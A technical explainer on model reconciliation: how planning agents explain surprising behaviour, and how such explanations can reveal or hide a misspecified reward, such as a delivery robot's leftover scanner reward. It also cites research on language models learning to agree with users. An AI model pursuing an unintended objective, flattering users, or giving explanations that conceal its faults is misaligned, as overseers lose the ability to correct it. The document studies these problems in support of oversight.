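# Model reconciliation: using explanations of surprising behaviour to find a wrong objective

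## Why an agent's behaviour can surprise its overseer

Model reconciliation is a method from AI planning for explaining an agent's behaviour to a person who did not expect it. It assumes that such a person often has a wrong or incomplete picture of the agent. The agent compares that picture with its own model of the task and reports a few differences that show why its behaviour was the best available. A group at Arizona State University introduced the method in 2017, mainly for robots.

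An agent's behaviour may surprise a person because they have a wrong picture of the agent, or because the agent is pursuing an objective that nobody intended. In the second case the person is right to be surprised, and it is the agent that needs correcting. Since an agent's objective is part of its model, a method that lists differences between models might also reveal a wrong objective, depending on which differences the agent reports.

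The overseer is the person who sets or supervises the task and judges the agent's behaviour. Papers in the field more often use "human" or "user", and tend to call the agent a "robot" even when it has no body.

Surprise alone is weak evidence of a fault. People are surprised when what they see doesn't match what they believe about the agent, even if the agent is right. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move. Everyone watching would want to know how it happened. People also tend to let odd behaviour pass when they trust whoever is acting. A faulty agent that does exactly what its overseer expects will prompt no questions.

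### Plans, policies and what makes them optimal

The agents discussed here make a series of connected choices, each of which affects what they can do next. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the single decisions, such as classifying an image, that shaped much of the early research on explainable AI. A list of the features that influenced one action doesn't show how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective, so explaining the action requires a description of the whole task.

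The simplest such description is a classical planning model, $M = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$. Here $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, and a state is the subset of them that is true at a given moment. $A$ is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, taking it leads to the state

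$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

$I$ is the initial state, $G$ is the goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and $C$ assigns each action a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. The cost of a valid plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an invalid plan has infinite cost. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

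*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. The preconditions of its "move" action are that the robot is at the starting point, its arm is tucked in and its torso is lowered. The effects are that the robot is at the destination and no longer at the starting point. If the Fetch drives off with its arm stretched out, it can topple over.

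Many tasks do not fit this model, because actions have uncertain results or because success is a matter of degree. Researchers describe these tasks with a Markov decision process, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma, s_0 \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $s_0$ the starting state. The transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent has a policy, which assigns an action to every state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and more than one policy can be optimal.

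A classical goal is either reached or missed, but a reward function can be a sum of many terms, and a forgotten term still counts towards the total. It therefore helps to separate the objective from the rest of the model. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) calls a model without its reward the domain. The word can also cover a planning model without its goal, though planning papers often use it more narrowly, for the facts and actions alone.

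### Two models of the same agent

An optimal plan is optimal in some particular model. The agent plans from its own, written $M^R$, which holds the actions, effects, costs, starting state and goal or reward that it works with. The overseer judges the result from a different one, $M^H$, which holds what the overseer believes $M^R$ to be. (Later papers often write $M^R_h$ for the overseer's model of the agent, and keep $M^H$ for the person's own abilities and goals. The 2017 notation is simpler, and enough when the overseer only watches.)

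A plan $\pi$ is surprising if it is optimal in the agent's model and not in the overseer's. If $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of the plan in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the best plan in that model, the condition is

$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{and} \quad C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}.$$

An agent's plan can be suboptimal in the overseer's model either because it works but another plan has a lower cost, or because it does not work there at all, which makes its cost infinite. For a Markov decision process, the same comparison uses the expected reward of policies.

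Suppose a Fetch robot has to carry a block from one place to another. Its optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If the overseer doesn't know about either requirement, the tuck surprises her, because in her model the robot could pick up the block, move and put it down without it. Once she accepts that moving requires a tucked arm, the four-step plan is optimal in her model too, even though she still doesn't know about the torso requirement.

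The definition allows the two models to differ in any respect, so the overseer may be wrong about the agent's abilities, the state of the world or what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a rescue robot whose commander has a map from before the disaster. Rubble has since closed some paths and opened others, so the robot takes routes that make no sense on the old map. The three researchers note that the robot could equally have lost a capability or had its goals change, and that their algorithms treat all these differences alike. This is convenient for computing explanations, but the distinction matters to an overseer, who may need to repair a changed goal but only needs to learn about a blocked hallway.

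### Gaps in knowledge, reasoning and vocabulary

Comparing $M^R$ with $M^H$ captures what the overseer does not know. Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-aware AI*, adds two other gaps between people and AI systems, in reasoning ability and in vocabulary, and illustrates all three with a robot that makes tea.

A user asks a robot for a cup of tea, and the robot pours cold water over the tea bag. The user doesn't know that the robot cannot safely handle a kettle but can heat a cup with a tea bag in the microwave. Once the user knows this, the cold water makes sense. Not knowing what the robot can do can also lead the user to make the wrong request. In another version, the user doesn't specify which tea to use because they expect the robot to take the good tea bags from the shelf beside it, rather than the cheap ones in the next room. But the robot cannot reach the shelf, so it fetches the cheap ones.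 It has followed the request without making the tea the user wanted, which Mechergui and Sreedharan formally define as reward misspecification.

Even when an overseer and an agent know the same things, they may differ in reasoning ability. People have limited time and memory for working out consequences, and a planner may be far better or far worse at it. An overseer with a perfect copy of the agent's model might still be unable to tell whether a delivery round with fifty stops visits them in a good order. The formal definition of a surprising plan ignores this difference by assuming that the overseer can find the optimal plan in $M^H$. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a person with the same planning ability as the machine. Other methods address the difference by simplifying the model, for instance by describing the robot as "dipping" the tea bag instead of listing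 its joint angles.

Differences in vocabulary hinder explanation more than they cause surprise. A person thinks about making tea in terms of kettles and tea bags, whereas a system that has learned from data may represent the task in numbers that mean nothing to a lay user. A shared word can also refer to different things for the person and the system. If the robot cannot tell good tea bags from cheap ones, even a clear instruction to use the good ones will not help.

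Model reconciliation primarily addresses gaps in knowledge. Its basic form assumes that the overseer reasons well and shares the agent's vocabulary.

### Changing the plan or changing the overseer's mind

An agent that can foresee the overseer's surprise can either choose a plan closer to what the overseer expects or keep its plan and explain it.

Behaviour that an agent chooses because it matches the overseer's expectations, even at some cost, is called explicable. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, introduced the idea with a robot that has to darken a room. It could lower the blinds, switch off the lights or smash the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, smashing the bulbs may be the cheapest plan in its own model, and the people in the room would be appalled. So Zhang and colleagues have the agent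 look for the plan that minimises

$$\mathrm{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{dist}(\pi, \pi^H),$$

where $\pi^H$ is the plan the overseer expects, "dist" measures how far the agent's plan departs from it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the departure matters.

The agent has no direct access to what the overseer expects. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people watch plans unfold and label each action with the task it seemed to serve. Observers left the label empty when they could see no purpose in an action. In their example, a rover drives to one square and then straight back, and the drive back gets no label. One simple explicability score is the share of actions that have a label. A program trained on such examples can estimate the score of a new plan without an explicit $M^H$.

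Explicable behaviour is a limited safeguard. The expected plan may be inefficient, or the agent may be unable to carry it out. Sreedharan points out that research on explicable behaviour generally assumes that the person has stated the goal correctly and completely, and that when the person misunderstands the task, an agent that does what they expect can still produce a result they did not want.

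The agent can instead explain its plan. In most earlier work, the planner justified its decisions by reference to its own model, which Chakraborti and colleagues called a soliloquy. This may satisfy an expert who is debugging the planner and knows how it works, but it relies on premises that someone with a different model does not share. They proposed to treat an explanation as a change to the listener's model. The agent keeps its plan and gives the overseer a set of updates, each of which adds a fact to $M^H$ or removes one, until the plan is optimal in the updated model. Every update must agree with $M^R$, so the agent may omit facts but not invent them. The plan must be optimal, not just workable, because a person who asks "why this?" usually has an alternative in mind, and the explanation has to show that the alternative is no better.

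On this view an explanation can be much shorter than the full list of differences, and finding the shortest one requires a search through possible models. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this brevity an advantage, noting that a doctor tells a patient less than she would tell a colleague. The rescue commander also has more urgent work during a disaster than hearing about every collapsed wall. An agent can also combine the two responses by accepting a somewhat worse plan that needs less explaining.

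The weakest point of the 2017 formulation is that it takes $M^H$ as given. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls that assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home or in care, since no user will write out everything they believe about the robot. Its system uses a language model to predict where the two models differ, based on the user's question and the robot's own data. Most work on model reconciliation has also stayed within planning, where the method began. Baier and colleagues consider it just as relevant to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, but report that very little work has applied it to them.

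### The locked door and the scanner

A delivery robot has to take a parcel across a building. It can use corridor A at a cost of 4 or loop B at a cost of 7. The overseer expects the robot to take A, but it takes B.

The overseer does not know that the door on corridor A is locked, or that the robot's reward function still contains a term from an earlier task. That term gives a reward of 5 whenever the robot passes a scanner on loop B, which reduces B's net cost to 7 − 5 = 2. The two models are otherwise the same, so the gap between them comes only from what the overseer does not know.

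In planning terms, going by A has the precondition that the door is open. The overseer's model contains the fact "the door is open" and the agent's does not, so one update removes it. A different update adds the scanner payment. Since there are two possible updates, there are four models to consider:

| Model | Cost of A | Net cost of B | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's model, $M^H$ | 4 | 7 | A |
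| $M^H$ with the locked door | impossible | 7 | B |
| $M^H$ with the scanner payment | 4 | 2 | B |
| Both facts, which gives $M^R$ | impossible | 2 | B |

The route is surprising because B costs 7 and A costs 4 in the top row. B is optimal in each of the other rows, so either the locked door or the scanner payment is enough to explain the route. With the door locked, B is the only way through, whatever its cost. With the scanner payment alone, corridor A is open, but the robot still prefers B because it now costs 2 and A costs 4.

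*Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) uses a similar example, in which a robot leaves a room by an unexpected route because one of the doors is locked and the person does not know it. The locked door fully explains that robot's route, but the delivery robot's behaviour has a second cause, which the door in its building makes easy to miss.

Explicable behaviour would not reveal that cause. While the door is locked, the robot cannot take the route the overseer expects. If someone unlocks it, a robot that gives enough weight to her expectations will take corridor A, at a cost of 4 instead of 2. She will see nothing odd, and the scanner reward will stay in the reward function.

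An explanation could expose the wrong objective, but only if it mentions the scanner. If the overseer hears about the door, she will have it unlocked, and an agent that simply follows its reward will still take B the next day. If she hears about the scanner instead, she learns that the robot is working towards something nobody wants, and she can remove the reward attached to it. The robot will still take B until someone opens the door, but its objective will be right. Both explanations are true and each consists of a single update, so the robot could give her either one.

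## Deciding whether the overseer's picture or the agent's objective is at fault

Standard model reconciliation changes only the overseer's model because it assumes the agent's is correct. Chakraborti and colleagues mention in passing that the person could respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but their algorithms don't search for such a change. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019) state the assumption outright in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, reasoning that the robot would already have fixed any mistake it knew about. They still allow that an explanation may end in an "error report" if someone then finds that the robot's model is wrong.

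Assuming that the robot's model is correct is a sensible default for facts about the world. A robot that has just tried a door has more current information than someone with an old map, and anyone who doubts the robot can go and look. But no sensor reading can show a robot that its reward is wrong. When the delivery robot tells its overseer about the scanner payment, the update is true because the payment is in its reward function. She was mistaken about the robot, but not about what it should be doing. Because neither $M^R$ nor $M^H$ records what the overseer wants, model reconciliation treats every surprise as her error.

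Mechergui and Sreedharan add the missing record in their expectation alignment framework (NeurIPS 2024). They treat a reward function as someone's attempt to bring about certain outcomes, and judge it by whether those outcomes follow.

### From expectations to a reward

The framework describes outcomes by how often the agent visits each state. For a policy $\pi$, the occupancy frequency of a state $s$ is

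$$x^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The frequency of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in $s$, with later steps counting for less. Frequencies are scaled by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so that they add up to 1 over all states. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent's first action takes it to a state where it then stays, the starting state has a frequency of 0.1 and the final state 0.9. The frequency of taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $x^\pi(s,a)$, is defined the same way. The expected reward of a policy is proportional to $\sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, so the reward $R(s,a)$ acts as a weight on the frequency $x^\pi(s,a)$.

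An expectation set, $\mathbb{E}^H$, represents what the overseer wants. Each element is a triple $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k\rangle$ of a set of states, a relation (<, >, ≤, ≥ or =) and a threshold between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies the triple in a given domain if the total frequency of the states in $S_e$, computed with that domain's transitions, stands in the relation $\mathcal{O}$ to $k$. "Never enter $s$" becomes $\langle\{s\},=,0\rangle$, and "get to $s$" becomes $\langle\{s\},>,0\rangle$. The notation only has to be able to express what people want, and Mechergui and Sreedharan don't suppose that people think in such numbers. The notation can also express a wish for the agent to visit states in a certain order, if each state also records where the agent has already been.

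An overseer could in principle give the robot this set instead of a reward function. But the set may be huge, while a reward function is a few lines of code. The set may also include things she would never think to mention. For example, if she believes the robot can't jump onto the table, she won't think to tell it not to.

To choose a reward, the overseer has to predict what the agent will do with it. Her predictions depend on her version of the domain, $\mathcal{D}^H$, which may differ from the agent's, $\mathcal{D}^R$, in the available actions, their effects and the discount factor. The basic framework gives both domains the same states and starting state. Her predictions also depend on how well she reasons, which the framework represents with a planning function, $\mathcal{P}^H$, that takes a model and returns the policies she thinks the agent might choose in it. A reward $R$ is human-sufficient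 if every policy in $\mathcal{P}^H(\langle\mathcal{D}^H, R\rangle)$ satisfies every element of $\mathbb{E}^H$ in $\mathcal{D}^H$.

A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in $\mathcal{D}^R$ violates at least one expectation there. This holds even if other optimal policies meet every expectation, since the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer them. A policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies the whole expectation set in $\mathcal{D}^R$. Such a policy need not be optimal for the reward, so the agent may have to give up some reward to follow it. Sometimes no such policy exists, and then the agent should recognise that it cannot do what the overseer wants.

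### Two switches

Suppose an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The overseer wants the agent to reach the safe state. She believes the left switch leads there, but it leads to the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there are domains and expectation sets for which every human-sufficient reward is misspecified (their Theorem 1). The agent earns reward only by pressing a switch, so a reward function here is two numbers, $r_L$ for the left switch and $r_R$ for the right. Assume that the overseer predicts at least one policy, and only optimal ones. The reward looks right to her only if every policy she predicts presses left. Left must then be optimal in her domain, so $r_L \ge r_R$. The presses earn the same amounts in the agent's domain, so left is optimal there too, where it leads to the unsafe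 state. Every reward she would accept is therefore misspecified. A reward that reliably sends the agent to safety needs $r_R > r_L$, and she would reject it because it leads to disaster in her domain.

The proof works only because the reward is for pressing switches. If rewards could be attached to the end states, "1 for every step in the safe state" would look right to her and would also work. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) had already shown, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that when the effects of two actions are swapped like this, a reward attached to the actions leads the agent to the wrong state. They also proved that, when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward can stay correct under every possible change of transitions only if it also depends only on the state.

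That might suggest that the cure is to reward states and leave actions alone. But the theorem also holds in cases where this doesn't help. Suppose that the switches now send a parcel to one of two depots, and that the overseer wants the first depot to have an occupancy frequency between 0.4 and 0.6. She believes that the left switch sends the parcel there with probability 0.5 and the right switch with probability 0.2. The true figures are 0.8 and 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the frequencies are 0.45 and 0.18 in her domain and 0.72 and 0.45 in the agent's, so she needs the agent to press left in her domain and right in its own. Let $v$ be the extra reward, discounted and summed, that the first depot brings over the second. The advantage of left over right is

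$$(r_L - r_R) + (0.5-0.2)\,v \quad\text{in her domain, and}\quad (r_L - r_R) + (0.8-0.5)\,v \quad\text{in the agent's.}$$

The two are equal. Whatever the reward is for, it cannot favour left in one domain and right in the other.

In both examples the obstacle disappears once the overseer learns what the switches do. Her domain then matches the agent's, and a reward for pressing the right switch both looks right to her and works. She can learn this from an ordinary explanation, but the explanation won't change the reward, so she still has to rewrite it. Her expectation stays the same throughout, which is why Mechergui and Sreedharan want the agent to aim to meet it.

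An overseer's expectations can still guide an agent that cannot follow the overseer's instructions. In Mechergui (2024), *Goal Alignment*, a user who wants tea gives a household robot a complete plan that includes climbing a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot cannot climb ladders, but it can simulate the plan in the user's model and see that it ends with good tea made and a ladder standing by the cupboard. It then has to find out which of those facts the user cares about. Unlike an agent that aims for explicable behaviour, this robot tries to match the result the user expects, and its own plan may look nothing like the user's. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) also places itself between research on misspecified rewards and research on model reconciliation.

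### Methods that look for one true reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a "true" reward function. Much alignment research still starts from one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, a true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and the agent optimises an imperfect proxy for it.

The method closest to expectation alignment is inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in the environment that the designer had in mind. Their designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets about lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free test environment, so the robot concludes that it doesn't know how she feels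 about lava, and steers around it. Formally, if the true reward has weights $w^*$, the chance that she writes the reward $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, {w^*}^{\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind, $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature (such as dirt or grass) the robot encounters there when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how good she is at designing rewards. The robot infers the likely values of $w^*$ from $\tilde w$ and applies them in its actual environment.

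If the overseer's mistaken domain took the place of $\tilde M$, inverse reward design could handle the switches with some features but not others. If the features are the end states, the agent infers that the overseer wants the safe one and correctly presses right. If they are the presses, it infers that she likes the left switch, and ends up in the unsafe state. With the depots, the method fails either way, because no single set of weights fits both domains. Mechergui and Sreedharan are therefore right that their theorem rules out inverse reward design as a general solution, but the method can still succeed where one reward happens to suit both domains.

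Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not account for the overseer's mistake. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which only the human knows. Both players share one transition function, and the reward is the only private information. If an overseer demonstrated the task by pressing the left switch, a robot that valued end states would assume she knew where it led and conclude that she wanted the unsafe state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally, but does so by relying on the human being "a full information agent", which the overseer at the switches is not.

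There is evidence that a single reward can still explain a person's behaviour despite their false belief, if the agent takes the belief into account. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated users who misunderstood how their actions worked. A standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour failed on these users' demonstrations. The paper's algorithm recovered accurate rewards by first learning what the users believed and then using those beliefs to interpret the demonstrations. The rewards in this experiment depended only on states, which is the favourable case.

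How much a small mistake matters is less clear. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide range of models of human behaviour, an inferred reward is not guaranteed to work under different transitions, however small the difference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) traces this to changes in the reward that cancel out under one set of probabilities but not another. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a second state. Adding $X(1-p)$ to the reward for reaching the first and subtracting $Xp$ from the reward for reaching the second leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. If the true probability is $q$, the same change shifts the expected reward by $X(q-p)$, and $X$ can be as large as you like.

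These are worst cases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports experiments with simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the inferred reward was small as long as their behaviour stayed close to what the algorithm assumed. This offers little reassurance about the switches, where one wrong belief completely reverses the behaviour.

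### Telling the faults apart

The definitions suggest testing whether the agent's actual reward would satisfy the overseer's expectations, first in her domain and then in the agent's.

| In the overseer's domain | In the agent's domain | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | She has a false belief about the domain | Explain the domain to her |
| Works | Fails | She wrote the reward under a false belief | Correct the belief, then rewrite the reward |
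| Fails | Works or fails | Someone else set the reward, or training produced it | Trace the source and change the reward or the training |

When only the overseer's belief is wrong, she stops objecting as soon as she learns the facts. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, tested this kind of correction with people teaching an agent. The agent modelled its teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it knew and gave feedback to correct them. In an in-person study, this feedback made the teachers' actions significantly more informative.

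If the overseer wrote the reward under a false belief, learning the facts will explain the agent's behaviour to her, but she still won't accept the result. She will recognise the reward as her own and see why it failed. If someone shows her a working reward before correcting her belief about the switches, she will reject it.

People can also make this mistake when they rate an agent's behaviour instead of writing a reward. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes gave it credit for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose treating each rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened, so that the credit goes to grasping. Their work is theoretical, and the approach is limited because if evaluators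 never notice a bad feature of the behaviour, their ratings may contain no information about how bad it is.

A reward from somewhere else can be detected because it fails even in the overseer's own domain. With the scanner reward, for example, suppose she wants the parcel delivered and wants the robot to stay off the loop whenever the corridor is open. While the door is locked, the robot's behaviour satisfies both wishes. In her domain the door is open, but the same reward still sends the robot round the loop. Testing the reward against her outdated picture of the building therefore exposes a fault that the locked door hides.

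Training can also introduce a fault that nobody specified. According to *Epistemic Traps* (2026), training leaves language models with a tendency to equate satisfying users with agreeing with them. The paper's experiment asks a model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by either agreeing with the user or correcting them. The prompt is deliberately neutral, so any preference for agreeing must come from the model. This tendency is a false belief about what earns the score, but to an overseer it would look much like a wrong objective, and explaining the domain to her would not remove it.

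The test can miss a reward term that causes no trouble in either domain but would in a third. It can also miss some faults when an agent has several at once, as the delivery robot does. The test also requires knowing both the agent's reward and the overseer's expectations, and usually at least one has to be inferred.

### Coding errors and other limits

Mechergui and Sreedharan leave out mistakes in writing or communicating a reward, such as bugs in the code. Their definition of misspecification applies only to rewards that look right to the overseer, and a reward with a bug often won't. This matters most for an agent that infers the overseer's expectations from the reward. Suppose the overseer who has mixed up what the two switches do means to reward the left one, but accidentally types the reward for the right one. An agent that just follows the reward presses right and ends up safe, because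 the two mistakes cancel out. An agent that accounts for her false belief, and trusts that she typed what she meant, concludes that she wants the unsafe state and goes there. The same would happen with any reward that isn't really hers. A robot that read the scanner reward as a message from its overseer would conclude that she wanted it to pass the scanner.

The framework also assumes that the agent's domain is accurate. If the robot's domain wrongly lists the door as locked, the overseer is right and the robot's domain needs correcting. The framework further assumes that both domains and the planning function are known in advance.

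The assumption that expectations can be expressed as visit frequencies is fairly permissive, but frequencies are averages. A robot that blocks a fire exit all day on one day in ten can have the same frequency as one that blocks it for a tenth of every day, and an overseer may find one of these much worse. Recording in the state how long the exit has been blocked would separate the two cases, but it would make the model bigger. Reasons are harder to capture. The overseer may want the robot to take the loop because the corridor is shut, not because it gets a reward from a scanner. While the corridor door is locked, robots with and without the scanner reward visit the same places equally often, so no expectation set can tell them apart in that building. The overseer would have to inspect the reward itself or open the door to distinguish them.

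## Computing the smallest explanation that makes the plan make sense

An overseer who can't inspect the agent's reward or open the locked door depends on what the agent tells her. An agent that uses model reconciliation chooses what to tell her by trying small corrections on its copy of her model until its plan is the best one in that model.

### The formal problem

A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan $\pi^*$ and the two models $M^R$ and $M^H$, where the plan is optimal in $M^R$. The fullest account of the method comes from Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They define an explanation as a set of updates $\mathcal{E}$ that turns $M^H$ into a new model $\hat M$ in which

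$$C(\pi^*, \hat M) = C^*_{\hat M}.$$

An explanation is complete if it makes the plan optimal in this way. The updates must also agree with $M^R$, but the agent may still pass on any mistakes in that model.

The original definition was looser. Chakraborti and colleagues counted any set of true updates as an explanation if it narrowed the gap between the cost of the plan and the cost of the best plan:

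$$C(\pi^*, \hat M) - C^*_{\hat M} < C(\pi^*, M^H) - C^*_{M^H}.$$

Completeness was then desirable but optional, whereas the 2021 definition requires it. If the overseer has only one alternative in mind, such as taking the corridor, the agent only has to show that its plan works and costs less than that alternative, which can take fewer updates.

Showing that the plan works isn't enough, even if it is better than anything the overseer thought possible, because the explanation can make another plan seem better. Suppose a rescue robot tells its commander that a hallway has opened up, which makes the robot's route possible on her map. If her map also wrongly shows a blocked door beyond that hallway as open, she will now see a shorter route through the door and wonder why the robot isn't taking it.

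Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition by letting the plan's cost in $\hat M$ exceed the optimum by a small amount $\delta$, to represent a person who is satisfied with a nearly optimal plan.

### Turning a model into a list of features

To search through models, the agent first writes each one as a set of features, $\Gamma(M)$. A feature is a single statement of one of these types:

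- fact $f$ is true at the start
- fact $f$ is part of the goal
- action $a$ requires $f$
- action $a$ makes $f$ true
- action $a$ makes $f$ false
- action $a$ costs $c$

A model update adds or removes one feature. The complete set of differences between the two models is $\Gamma(M^R)\,\Delta\,\Gamma(M^H)$, the features that appear in only one of them.

The agent searches through models, starting at $M^H$ and changing one feature at each step to match $M^R$. For each model it reaches, it runs a planner to find the cost of the best plan and compares that with the cost of $\pi^*$. If $M^H$ and $M^R$ differ in $k$ features, there are $2^k$ models to consider, and the agent may have to solve a separate planning problem for each.

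Goals and costs are on the list next to preconditions and effects, so the search gives a difference in objectives no special treatment.

### Four kinds of explanation

The agent could report every difference between its model and the overseer's, which is called a model patch. This explanation is always complete, because it turns the overseer's model into the agent's, and nothing she later learns about the agent can invalidate it. But it can be very long.

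A plan patch includes only the differences that concern actions in the plan. Like a model patch, it needs no search, but it can include irrelevant differences and omit relevant ones. The delivery robot plans to take loop B, so a plan patch would include the scanner payment, which changes the cost of B, and omit the locked door, which affects only corridor A. If the door were the only difference, the patch would be empty and the overseer would learn nothing from it.

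A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of updates that makes the plan optimal:

$$\mathcal{E}^{MCE} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E}} \left|\,\Gamma(\hat M)\,\Delta\,\Gamma(M^H)\right| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*,\hat M) = C^*_{\hat M}.$$

The overseer may later learn another true fact that makes the plan look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of facts that prevents this. The plan must be optimal in $\hat M$ and in every model the overseer could reach from it by learning more true facts about the agent.

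| Kind | Always complete? | Can a later true fact overturn it? | Size | Where the search starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | Every difference in the plan's actions | No search |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Every difference | No search |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | Smallest complete set | Overseer's model |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | No | At least as large as the minimally complete set | Agent's model |

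When several minimal explanations are the same size, the published algorithm for minimally complete explanations picks one at random. People may not find them equally good. In an earlier study by the same group, participants sometimes interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer those about the effects of actions.

For the delivery robot, the locked door and the scanner payment are each a minimally complete explanation. Each is also minimally monotonic, because B stays optimal when the overseer learns the other fact. Which one she hears depends on chance or on how someone has written the model. If the payment is a separate feature, she is as likely to hear about the scanner as about the door. If it is part of the cost of B, changing that cost from 7 to 2 takes two updates, one to remove the old cost and one to add the new. The door is then the shorter explanation,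 so she will not hear about the scanner.

### The Fetch robot, model by model

The Fetch robot's plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Its overseer knows that it can tuck its arm and that it has a separate "crouch" action that lowers its torso. She is missing three facts:

- *arm*: moving requires a tucked arm
- *torso*: moving requires a lowered torso
- *tuck*: tucking the arm also lowers the torso

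Three differences give eight possible models. If every action costs 1, they compare as follows.

| What the overseer has learned | Steps in the best plan | Does the robot's four-step plan work? | Is it optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Yes | No |
| *arm* | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| *torso* | 4 | No | No |
| *tuck* | 3 | Yes | No |
| *arm* and *torso* | 5 | No | No |
| *arm* and *tuck* | 4 | Yes | Yes |
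| *torso* and *tuck* | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| All three | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts in the top row, where the robot's plan has one step too many, and then tries single updates. If the overseer learns only *torso*, the plan looks worse, because she now thinks the robot has to crouch and doesn't think tucking its arm will do that. Learning only *tuck* makes no difference, because she still sees no reason for the robot to lower its torso. Learning only *arm* makes the tuck necessary and the plan optimal, so the search ends after testing at most four models.

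Another true fact can easily overturn this explanation. Suppose the overseer later reads in the manual that the robot must also lower its torso before moving. She now expects a five-step plan with both a tuck and a crouch, and thinks the robot's plan will fail, so she understands the plan less well than she did before reading the manual.

To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the search starts from the agent's model in the bottom row and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave out. Leaving out *tuck* makes the plan look unworkable, so the search rejects every explanation without it, including *arm* alone. The robot can leave out either *arm* or *torso*, but not both. Sreedharan and colleagues give *torso* and *tuck* as the answer, but the table shows that *arm* and *tuck* would work equally well. The search tests five of the eight models.

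All three missing facts concern moving or tucking, and the plan includes both actions, so the plan patch and the model patch each list all three.

### What the search costs

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithms on three standard planning domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), exploring with a planetary rover (Rover) and delivering packages (Logistics). They simulated an overseer by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model. The table gives the range over four problems in each domain, all run on a 12-core machine.

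| | Blocksworld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the models | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Updates in the plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Updates in the minimally complete explanation | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Time to find it, in seconds | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |
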